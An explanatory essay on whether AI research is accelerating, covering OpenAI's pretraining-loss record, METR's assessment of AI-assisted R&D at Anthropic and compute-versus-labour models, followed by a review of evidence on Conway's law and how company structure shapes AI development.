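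On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%.

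In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of the record, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one at the new.

Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, predict a slowdown instead. Suppose 0.30 of the loss is removable, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of what is left. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.030, the second by 0.027 and the third by 0.024. If compute grows at a steady rate, the curve should flatten. It became steeper, so OpenAI must have improved its methods, increased compute unusually quickly, or both.

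OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation of its research. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. This explanation fits the long flat stretch before the drop. If it is right, much of the acceleration came from a backlog of unapplied research, and the new rate will not last.

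Measurement may also have distorted the curve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new way of dividing text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not explain a drop in 2026. Zvi also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Zvi doubts this.

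The flat stretch is evidence of how a slowdown can mislead. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but had a loss close to GPT-4's. In that time OpenAI improved its models mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

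| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had practically the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and was less capable. Someone who tracked only pretraining loss in 2025 could therefore have concluded that progress had almost halted.

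Loss has a floor, because nobody can predict every token of a text. OpenAI does not know where that floor is. Loss would fall more and more slowly as it neared the floor, but Pachocki expects that each small reduction would then bring a larger gain in intelligence, so the floor on loss need not limit capability.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the speed of AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

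Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access. According to extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it shared test scores for unreleased models, training-compute figures, and past data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also shared staff numbers, surveys and spending on AI agents, and METR interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

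The central measurement used AECI, which combines hundreds of mostly internal tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends partly on models that the public cannot use. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

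More broadly, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may still have contributed to progress at its old pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Staff said that AI mainly assisted them and rarely did research alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and a company does not speed up as much as its individual staff do, partly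 because people still have to coordinate.

In the assessment, METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it had little confidence in this conclusion. Some forecasters nonetheless shortened their timelines after reading the report.

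Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said in ETV Bharat that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Members of the METR team also disagreed about how to interpret what they saw.

METR said its estimate might be too high because AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It also said the estimate might be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and automating more research could speed up progress further (German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

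In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer raises an objection to the assessment that centres on the comparison with slow early growth. The writer points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

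dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, offers another reading of METR's chart. A single large jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the scores quite well. A jump happens once, so this reading implies a slower pace from now on than METR's estimate does.

Both objections are plausible, and the redactions make them hard to settle. The objections are mainly about whether AI assistance caused the speedup and whether the speedup will last. Neither is a reason to think that better hardware caused it.

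It is also unclear how much the test scores mean for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmark trends suggest. Naam also reports that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Naam uses little Anthropic data, so this does not contradict METR's measurement, but it is a good reason not to assume that "twice as fast" applies to everything.

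### Improvements that need large models

Algorithmic progress may itself need more compute, which is the strongest reason to doubt that it could replace hardware growth. Some improvements help only in large models, and researchers need chips to test their ideas.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's advantage can grow with scale. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses them all. The mixture-of-experts model might be 1.1 times as efficient as the dense model in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Every tenfold increase in compute would then multiply the advantage by about 1.3. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, the advantage would grow 15% a year without anyone having a new idea.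 That growth would end if training runs stopped getting larger.

Real algorithms behave this way too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. From small-scale experiments and other published results, they could explain less than 100-fold. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the previous design grows with compute, so small models have benefited much less from algorithmic progress than large ones.

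Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without better chips or more of them. But he thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure progress by comparing new methods with those of a few months earlier, at today's scale. That comparison leaves out the growing benefit of old inventions, which a comparison with methods from 2012 would include. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

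Frequent measurement solves only part of the problem. Some ideas that fail at 10²⁶ FLOP might work at 10²⁸, and researchers could not find or use them if training runs stayed at 10²⁶. The number of such ideas is unknown.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Economists describe how one input can stand in for another with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Applied to AI research, it is

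**R = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ**

R is the speed of research, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily labour can replace compute, and the whole disagreement is about its value.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights of 0.5 and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the function becomes

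**R = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)**

If compute stays at 1 and labour rises to 10, research speed is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. However much labour grows, the 0.5 for compute remains, so research speed cannot exceed 1 / 0.5 = 2. Even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would at most double the pace, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

The table gives research speed for other elasticities, with equal weights and the same amount of compute throughout.

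| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 2.7× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 5.3× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000× | 2.0× | 8.3× | 32× | 266× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 16× | no cap | no cap |

If the elasticity σ is 1 or more, the speedup has no cap. Below 1, the cap is (1/α)^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is very sensitive to σ. With α = 0.5, the cap is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when σ is 0.8, and 512 when σ is 0.9. A small error in estimating σ can therefore change the predicted cap from a minor speedup to a very large one.

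Even the lowest cap in the table, twice today's speed, limits how fast research can go but not how capable AI can eventually become. The cap rises in proportion to compute, so a company with three times as many chips for experiments could reach six times today's speed. If both inputs stopped growing, research effort would stay at its present level, though progress could still slow as the easier ideas ran out.

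**Estimates of the elasticity.** In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their spending on research compute and staff as the relative costs of the two changed between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, σ was well above 1, which implies no cap. They then assumed that useful experiments must be about as large as the leading models of the day, and so become more expensive as models grow. With that assumption, σ was close to zero, and extra labour would be almost useless without extra compute.

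The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are informative about large models. Four companies over ten years are also a small sample, and none of them had AI that could do much of the research itself. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR returned to the question in July 2026, modelling whether feedback from AI doing AI research could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's *Notes* summarises their work.

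The 1.9-fold speedup METR measured at Anthropic allows a rough comparison between values of σ. If experiment compute had stayed the same and σ were 0.5, that speedup would require 19 times as much research labour, and the company would already be close to the cap. If σ were 2, about three times as much labour would be enough, and progress could still get much faster. Anthropic's experiment compute has probably grown, which makes the comparison less clear. But if progress accelerated well beyond double the old rate without a matching rise in compute, a very low elasticity would become hard to defend.

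Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and the rest of their work were a strict bottleneck, they could have produced at most twice as much useful code, however fast the agents were. The eightfold rise suggests that more code can partly replace other work.

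The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but AI may write longer or less useful code. It is also about the balance between coding and other human work, so it does not show that labour can replace experiments. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers can also relax the compute constraint by choosing better experiments, which works like extra compute in the CES function. If each experiment became twice as informative, effective K would rise to 2, and the cap in the case with σ = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 4. AI that became good at choosing experiments would therefore add effective compute as well as labour, though it could help less with ideas that researchers can test only at full scale.

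Faster code has a similar effect, because the same chips can run more experiments. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The original code must have been very inefficient, and a large training run at typical utilisation has much less room to improve.

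AI agents did much worse on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already found most of the easy improvements. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, according to The Decoder. People spend roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain, and most of that time goes into ideas that fail. The agents had some useful ideas but few original ones. The Decoder notes that the newest generation of models could do better.

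In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the forecasting group AI Futures Project propose that companies move chips from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, so the cap would cut its research compute by about three-quarters. They expect this shortage of experiment compute to slow progress without stopping it.

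## Conway's law and the evidence for it

The second claimed ceiling on AI progress is how organisations divide up the work of improving chips and algorithms. The claim rests on Conway's law, the idea that a design copies the communication structure of the group that produced it. Researchers have tested the law mostly on software and manufactured products. Designs often match the structure of the organisations that produced them, with many exceptions, but organisations with very different structures have built products that do the same job.

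### Conway's argument

Conway was writing for computer professionals but meant his argument to cover any design, including a weapon system, a law or a theory of why an aircraft crashed. It has four steps:

1. A system consists of parts, and some of the parts connect to each other.
2. Each part has a designer, which may be one person or a group.
3. Two parts can work together only if their designers have agreed how, for example on the format of the data that passes between them. To agree, they must communicate.
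4. If two parts do not connect, their designers have nothing to agree on, so there is no line of communication between them.

The connections between a system's parts match the lines of communication between its designers. Managers have to divide people into groups before anyone knows the best design, so the division rules out some designs.

One of Conway's examples is a research contractor that had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate code into instructions for a machine. The contractor assigned five people to the COBOL compiler and three to the ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

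Step 4 is the weakest, because designers of unconnected parts may still talk to each other. Conway conceded in a note that this step might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. He expected the effect to be strongest in large organisations, which are less flexible. Managers under pressure assign too many people to a project, then restrict who talks to whom so that some work gets done. The design then breaks up along the same lines.

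### Mapping parts onto teams

Suppose three teams write the software for a delivery robot. The vision team writes the camera software and the object recogniser, the movement team writes the route planner and the motor controller, and the power team writes the battery monitor. The movement team talks to both other teams, but the vision and power teams never talk to each other.

| Who builds the two components | Do they communicate? | Possible connections |
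|---|---|---|
| Both by the vision team | Yes | 1 |
| Both by the movement team | Yes | 1 |
| Vision team and movement team | Yes | 4 |
| Movement team and power team | Yes | 2 |
| Vision team and power team | No | 2 |

The organisation can make eight of the ten possible connections. Each connection can be present or absent, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to connect the components, and this organisation can produce 2⁸ = 256 of them. For instance, it cannot connect the battery monitor directly to the camera software so that the camera takes fewer pictures when power is low. The teams could pass the signal through the route planner instead, which would be clumsier but might work.

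A mapping that preserves connections in this way is called a homomorphism. If f(x) is the team that builds component x, the condition is

**if x and y connect, then f(x) and f(y) are the same team, or two teams that communicate**

Several components can map to one team. For example, the camera software and the object recogniser both map to the vision team, and the five components map to three teams in total. The two structures can be identical only if each component has its own team.

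*Conway's Law, Revised from a Mathematical Viewpoint* (Matsutani, Ohmori and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker definition of a homomorphism than the usual one, so that two connected components can collapse into a single point. This resolves an apparent counterexample to the law, that one programmer working alone can write software with a very complicated structure. With only one programmer, all the connections fall inside a single point, so the condition allows any design. It also allows any design if every team talks to every other team.

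If an organisation lacks a line of communication that its ideal system needs, Matsutani and colleagues expect it to build a reduced version of that system. But the mapping does not require an organisation to make every connection it can, so a group whose members all talk to each other could still build a system with few connections. The mapping alone therefore does not establish that designs are copies of organisations.

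### How often designs match organisations

The mirroring hypothesis, the testable form of Conway's law, predicts that links between the parts of a product match links between the people who build them. It does not specify which causes which. A company might, for example, organise its teams around a product whose design is already settled.

*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies. Of these, 68 examined whether the links matched, and the rest examined the performance of organisations whose links did or did not match. The table covers the first group.

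| Setting | Studies | Matched | Partly matched | Did not match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Within a firm | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances between firms | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All studies of firms | 50 | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

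The percentages are a rough guide, because the sample is not random and Colfer and Baldwin used their own judgement to classify the results. Still, the difference between firms and open projects is large. Most of the open projects developed open-source software, which anyone can read and modify.

Colfer and Baldwin attribute the difference to how contributors coordinate. In a firm, people working on connected parts usually need to talk. In an open project, a contributor can read the current code, change it and see what happens, and others can undo the change if it causes trouble. In some programming contests, competitors build on each other's code without cooperating. This undermines step 3 of Conway's argument, because people can connect two parts without negotiating.

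A few firms have also deliberately designed products that did not match their own structure. Colfer and Baldwin describe four cases in which a close-knit team created a modular design, one made of largely independent parts. Examples include Black & Decker's range of power tools, which shared standard components, and Sony's Walkman. These cases contradict the claim that designs are copies of the organisation's structure, but they are consistent with the mapping, which allows a close-knit team to build any design. Colfer and Baldwin treat them as contradicting Conway's prediction.

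### Similar products from different organisations

A more direct test is to compare products that do the same job but come from different kinds of organisation. In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) compared software from large open-source projects, whose contributors were mostly volunteers in many countries, with software developed by small, dedicated teams, usually within one company. The mirroring hypothesis predicts that the scattered volunteers will write more modular software.

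The researchers measured modularity by propagation cost, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files. A lower propagation cost means a more modular program. For example, a program might have six files, in which A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F could affect four files (F, E, C and A). A change to D or E could affect three files, a change to B or C could affect two, and a change to A could affect only A. The average is 2.5 files out of six, so the propagation cost is 42%.

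| Type of product | Open-source project | Dedicated team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance (GnuCash, MyBooks) | 7.7% | 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor (AbiWord, StarWriter) | 8.3% | 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet (Gnumeric, StarCalc) | 23.6% | 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system (Linux, Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system (Linux, Apple's XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database (MySQL, Berkeley DB) | 11.3% | 43.2% | 3.8 |

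The open-source product was more modular in all five product types. If organisation made no difference, the chance of this would be about 3%. The paper's abstract mentions differences of up to a factor of eight, but the largest in its results is about six.

Gnumeric had by far the highest propagation cost of the open-source products, so MacCormack and colleagues looked at who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, and the top four contributors about 70%. In the Apache web server, a much more modular open-source program, the top four had made less than 25%. Gnumeric's developers were organised more like a small company team, which fits the hypothesis. However, the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the result.

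The comparison is good evidence that organisation and design are correlated, but it does not show that organisation shapes design. MacCormack and colleagues offer other explanations. Project leaders may choose a modular design because it makes volunteering easier. Volunteers may also join modular projects and ignore others, so only modular projects grow large. In that case the design would shape the organisation. Gnumeric's history is also consistent with this. The number of people contributing each year fell from over 50 to between 10 and 15, perhaps because newcomers had to understand so much of the code.

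This result may still be compatible with the low rate of mirroring that Colfer and Baldwin found in open projects. Four of the five supportive studies of open projects in their review also found that the code was modular, but only one found that connections in the code matched communication between people. A loose organisation may tend to produce a loosely connected product even when the individual links do not match.

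Both kinds of organisation produced working spreadsheets, databases and operating systems. MacCormack and colleagues matched the products by purpose and size but did not check every function, so the products may have differed in what they could do. They found a difference in how far a change could spread through the code, which affects how easily programmers can improve it.

### Organisation and software faults

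Organisational structure could also affect how well a product works. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested this on Windows Vista in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*. Several thousand engineers developed Vista, which consisted of 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) with more than 50 million lines of code.

The researchers described the organisation behind each binary with eight measures, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those engineers had since left Microsoft, and how many parts of the company had made at least a tenth of the edits. They fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the others would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They compared its predictions with those of models that used more traditional measures of the code.

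Precision is the share of binaries flagged as failure-prone that really were, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model found.

| Information used by the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between programs | 74.4% | 69.9% |
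| Share of the code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational model did best on both counts. But one of its eight measures was the number of edits to a binary, which also appears in the model based on code changes, so not all of its success came from information about the organisation. The difficulty of some parts of Windows may also explain both why more engineers worked on them and why they had more faults. Nagappan and colleagues did not measure whether the structure of Windows matched that of Microsoft, as Conway's law predicts, so their results support a link between organisation and quality rather than the law itself.

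*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software is better when communication between developers matches the structure of the code. The study covered 25 large open-source projects, using years of records from code repositories, mailing lists and bug trackers. For each project, it measured how often developers who worked on the same file, or on two related files, also communicated with each other. It found no relation between this measure and the number of bugs or the amount of code that developers later had to change. Allowing for delayed effects made no difference, and any effect was orders of magnitude smaller than those of other factors.

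Earlier studies had mixed results. MacCormack and colleagues cite one software project in which developers finished tasks faster when their communication matched the dependencies in the code, and a car project in which better-matched teams produced better subsystems. *Identifying Coordination Problems in Software Development* (Amrit, van Hillegersberg and Kumar, 2012) describes another software project in which matching had little to do with whether most new versions of the program compiled. Its developers worked in different places and coordinated in ways other than talking directly.

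Matching teams to software therefore seems to help in some settings and make little difference in others. Mauerer and colleagues studied only open-source projects, where contributors can coordinate through the code, so their result may not apply to companies. It is still a reason to doubt that a mismatch always does serious damage.

### When a good match becomes a trap

A close match between organisation and product can be harmful if the best design changes. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) studied companies that made lithography machines for chipmakers. MacCormack and colleagues recount that market leadership changed hands with each new generation of machines. The leading companies struggled with innovations that changed how the components fitted together, which Henderson and Clark called architectural innovations.

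The robot example shows how this can happen. A vision team assigned to build a better camera and a power team assigned to make the battery last longer can both do excellent work for years. Suppose a competitor then finds that robots run much longer when the camera and battery continually adjust to each other. Nobody in the first company is responsible for that connection, and the people who would have to discuss it have never needed to talk. According to Colfer and Baldwin, the established equipment makers had trouble even seeing the advantages of the new designs.

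Colfer and Baldwin found five cases of this trap among the 64 studies of how well firms performed. Matched organisations did well in 21 studies and badly in six, while unmatched ones did well in 13 and badly in ten. In another 20 results, firms divided tasks to match the product but made sure their staff understood more than their own part. All of these firms did well, but researchers prefer to study successful companies, so failures of this approach may be missing.

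The trap held back particular companies, but other companies built the new machines. Conway noticed a similar pattern in compilers, where the big advances in design came when new groups entered the field, first small university teams and then independent software companies. A company that cannot change its structure may therefore lose its lead without stopping progress in its field. Progress would be at greater risk if every company had the same structure, or if entering the field were too expensive for any new group.

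### Reorganising first

If structure shapes design, managers can choose the design they want and reorganise the teams to produce it. Software engineers call this the inverse Conway manoeuvre. Conway recommended something similar in 1968, writing that managers should organise a design effort around the need for communication. He added that the first design is almost never the best, so organisations should stay lean and flexible. In the robot company, a regular meeting between the vision and power teams would raise the number of available designs from 256 to all 1,024.

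Reorganising works only if managers know which parts depend on each other. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Ford tried to have suppliers design and test whole sections of its cars. Colfer and Baldwin report that Ford moved quickly and failed, while Hyundai made a similar change more slowly and seemed to be succeeding. Parts of a car can affect each other in ways that engineers have not yet discovered, and the resulting problems are harder to solve when different companies design the parts. The review found ten cases in which organisations performed poorly because they had divided up the work too early.

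In *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs* (2022), the software consultant Mathias Verraes argues that new teams will not change an existing system if it is hard to change. Verraes describes a client in a field with complicated regulations, whose founders wanted to keep the engineers out of that complexity. The engineers built general tools for making forms and rules, and experts without technical training used them to create features for customers. This worked well for anything the tools could handle, but everything else went back to the engineers, who often took shortcuts that made later changes harder. After a few years the design was hindering the company's growth, and Verraes thought that rearranging the teams could not have fixed it.

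Verraes proposes that a system copies its organisation only as far as the flexibility of its design allows. Managers can change the organisation first if the system is new or flexible, but engineers have to work on the design directly if it is rigid. The evidence is a consultant's own experience with a few clients, but the mechanism is plausible because engineers may have to rebuild each connection in an old system.

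Rigid designs can still change. When open-source developers rejected the code of the Mozilla web browser as too complex, a team at Netscape made it more modular without changing what it did. This is one of the four cases in Colfer and Baldwin's review of firms that broke with their own structure. A company can also abandon an old system and start again. Both options take time and money, so a rigid design is more likely to slow an organisation down than to stop it permanently.

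### From constrained designs to limited capability

Conway's wording has varied. He used "constrained" in 1968 and "inevitably" in a 2010 note, and in 2022 he told Verraes that he saw the relationship as "a constraint and no more". Even the strongest version describes only which designs an organisation produces. To argue from it that there is a limit on what anyone can build, one would also have to show that some capability requires particular connections between parts and that no workable organisation can make those connections.

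Conway's paper gives a reason to doubt the first premise. He assumed that a family of designs could meet any given requirement, and that an organisation's structure influences which of these designs it chooses. Losing some of them may do little harm. If the robot company's 256 available designs were a random sample of the 1,024, the best of them would on average be about the fourth best overall, since the expected rank is 1,025 / 257. But the sample is not random, because every missing design connects the power team's component to one of the vision team's. If every good robot needed such a connection, the company could not build a good robot.

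Even then, the limit would apply only to that company, and only until the two teams started talking. It would apply to a whole field only if the second premise also held, that no organisation could make the necessary connections. The most plausible case is a product too large for one team to build and too interconnected to divide between several. Everyone would have to talk to everyone else, which takes more time as a group grows. Colfer and Baldwin ask whether some products are too interdependent to break into modules, but leave the question open.

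If such a product exists, the obstacle to building it is the effort of communicating, which depends on the tools people have. Open-source contributors already connect many parts of their software without talking to each other.

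## Whether a company's structure limits the AI it can build

Conway's law applies less directly to an AI model than to ordinary software, because a training algorithm, rather than a person, sets most of the connections inside the model, regardless of which teams worked on it. The way a company divides its work among teams can still affect the data, tools and products around the model, and how many chips it gets.

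### Learned networks and the pipelines around them

The engineers in the robot example had to consider ten possible connections. A single neural network layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million. After each batch of training data, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each connection's weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts all the weights together to reduce it.

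One team might collect computer code for the training data while another collects mathematics. If connecting the two subjects helps the model predict text, training can form that connection without the teams agreeing on how it should work. This removes the step in Conway's argument where designers must negotiate before two parts can work together.

Boundaries do appear when teams train separate networks. Google had Imagen for images and Veo for video, alongside Gemini, its main family of models. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the company's AI laboratory, says a newer model, Gemini Omni, learns these abilities jointly. Engineers can also combine what separate networks have learned. In an early Google project, researchers trained 50 image models, including specialists in subjects such as cars and wild animals, and used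 them to teach a single model. That model was more accurate than any one model trained directly on the images.

Training a shared network on a new skill can make it worse at an old one, so two teams that never talk can still interfere with each other's work. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google DeepMind and led the conversation, was surprised by how much effort it takes to merge capabilities into one model.

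The table shows where a boundary between teams could matter. Post-training means the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, and serving means running the finished model for users.

| Stage | What people divide up | Possible effect of a team boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources and filters | Gaps, or two teams preparing the same material |
| Pretraining | Chips and researchers | Several smaller models instead of one large one |
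| Post-training | Skills, such as coding | A skill that nobody is responsible for, or gains in one skill that undo another |
| Evaluation | Tests | Weaknesses that no team looks for |
| Serving | Chips, again | Customers and researchers competing for the same hardware |
| Product | Search, phones, office software | Overlapping tools built on the same model |

These effects can make a model worse, later or less useful, but they do not give the network the shape of the organisation chart.

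### Divided data in business AI systems

BRG, the consultancy that applied Conway's law to an AI sales assistant, argues that "the silos in the org chart become the silos in the AI's world model". This describes some systems that businesses build from an existing model and their own data. Such systems often use retrieval, in which software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. If the search cannot reach the finance department's files, the model answers without them.

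BRG's ideal sales assistant would combine six sources: customer history, product catalogues, pricing models, competitive intelligence, support tickets and market data. Many useful questions need at least two sources. Six sources form 15 pairs, but three sources form only three, so an assistant with access to half the sources could cover only a fifth of the possible pairs.

However, the limit is in the system's access to data, not in the model. Once the finance department shares its prices, the same model can use them without retraining. BRG's further claim, that an assistant without pricing data doesn't even know such data exist, is doubtful. A language model learns from its general training that sales depend on prices, so it lacks only the company's own figures.

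BRG advises businesses, and its evidence for the size of the problem is thin. It cites an IBM study in which 83% of chief data officers named data silos as a barrier to innovation. The study shows that silos are a common complaint, but it does not measure how much they harm AI systems. BRG also misstates Conway's compiler example, describing four people and a single four-pass compiler.

In *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that a single task done by an AI agent may involve software, computers and data that different departments control. A business team may change its workflow within hours, while a company's data standards may last for years. The researchers, most of whom work for the consultancy PwC, propose a written contract for each part, stating who owns it, what it provides and how quickly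 it may change. A small test program applied their data rules correctly in all 1,024 combinations of artificial faults. But they have not yet tested their main hypothesis, that a business could add new abilities and new computing capacity independently.

Businesses can remove many of these barriers with simpler measures. BRG suggests a shared store of company knowledge for all AI applications and a finance representative on the sales assistant's team. Other barriers are deliberate. A company may have good reasons to keep medical or payroll records away from a sales assistant, even if that makes some of its answers worse.

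### Google

A bad structure can do more harm at companies that train their own models, because it can affect the model itself. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and for years ran it separately from Google Brain, an American research group that Jeff Dean had co-founded. Both worked on large language models. Dean recalls writing a half-page memo arguing that it was silly to split the company's best ideas and compute between teams that were not really collaborating.

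If a company splits its chips equally between two teams, each can train a model with only half the compute. With training compute growing fourfold a year, this puts each team six months behind where a single team would be. Five teams would each be about 14 months behind. Merging the teams can provide a one-time gain that makes up for this delay.

Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had caught it off guard. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became head of the merged laboratory. He and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees in *Google DeepMind* that the new unit would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". A year later, Google moved its remaining model-building teams there too. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that this would concentrate the work that needed the most compute and give product teams a single point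 of access to the models.

The results were mixed. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was a success, and much of the industry thought it had closed the gap with Google's rivals, according to Business Standard's *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*. Then Google fell behind again. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Pichai promised the next major model for June 2026 and most observers expected Gemini 3.5 Pro, but that it never came out.

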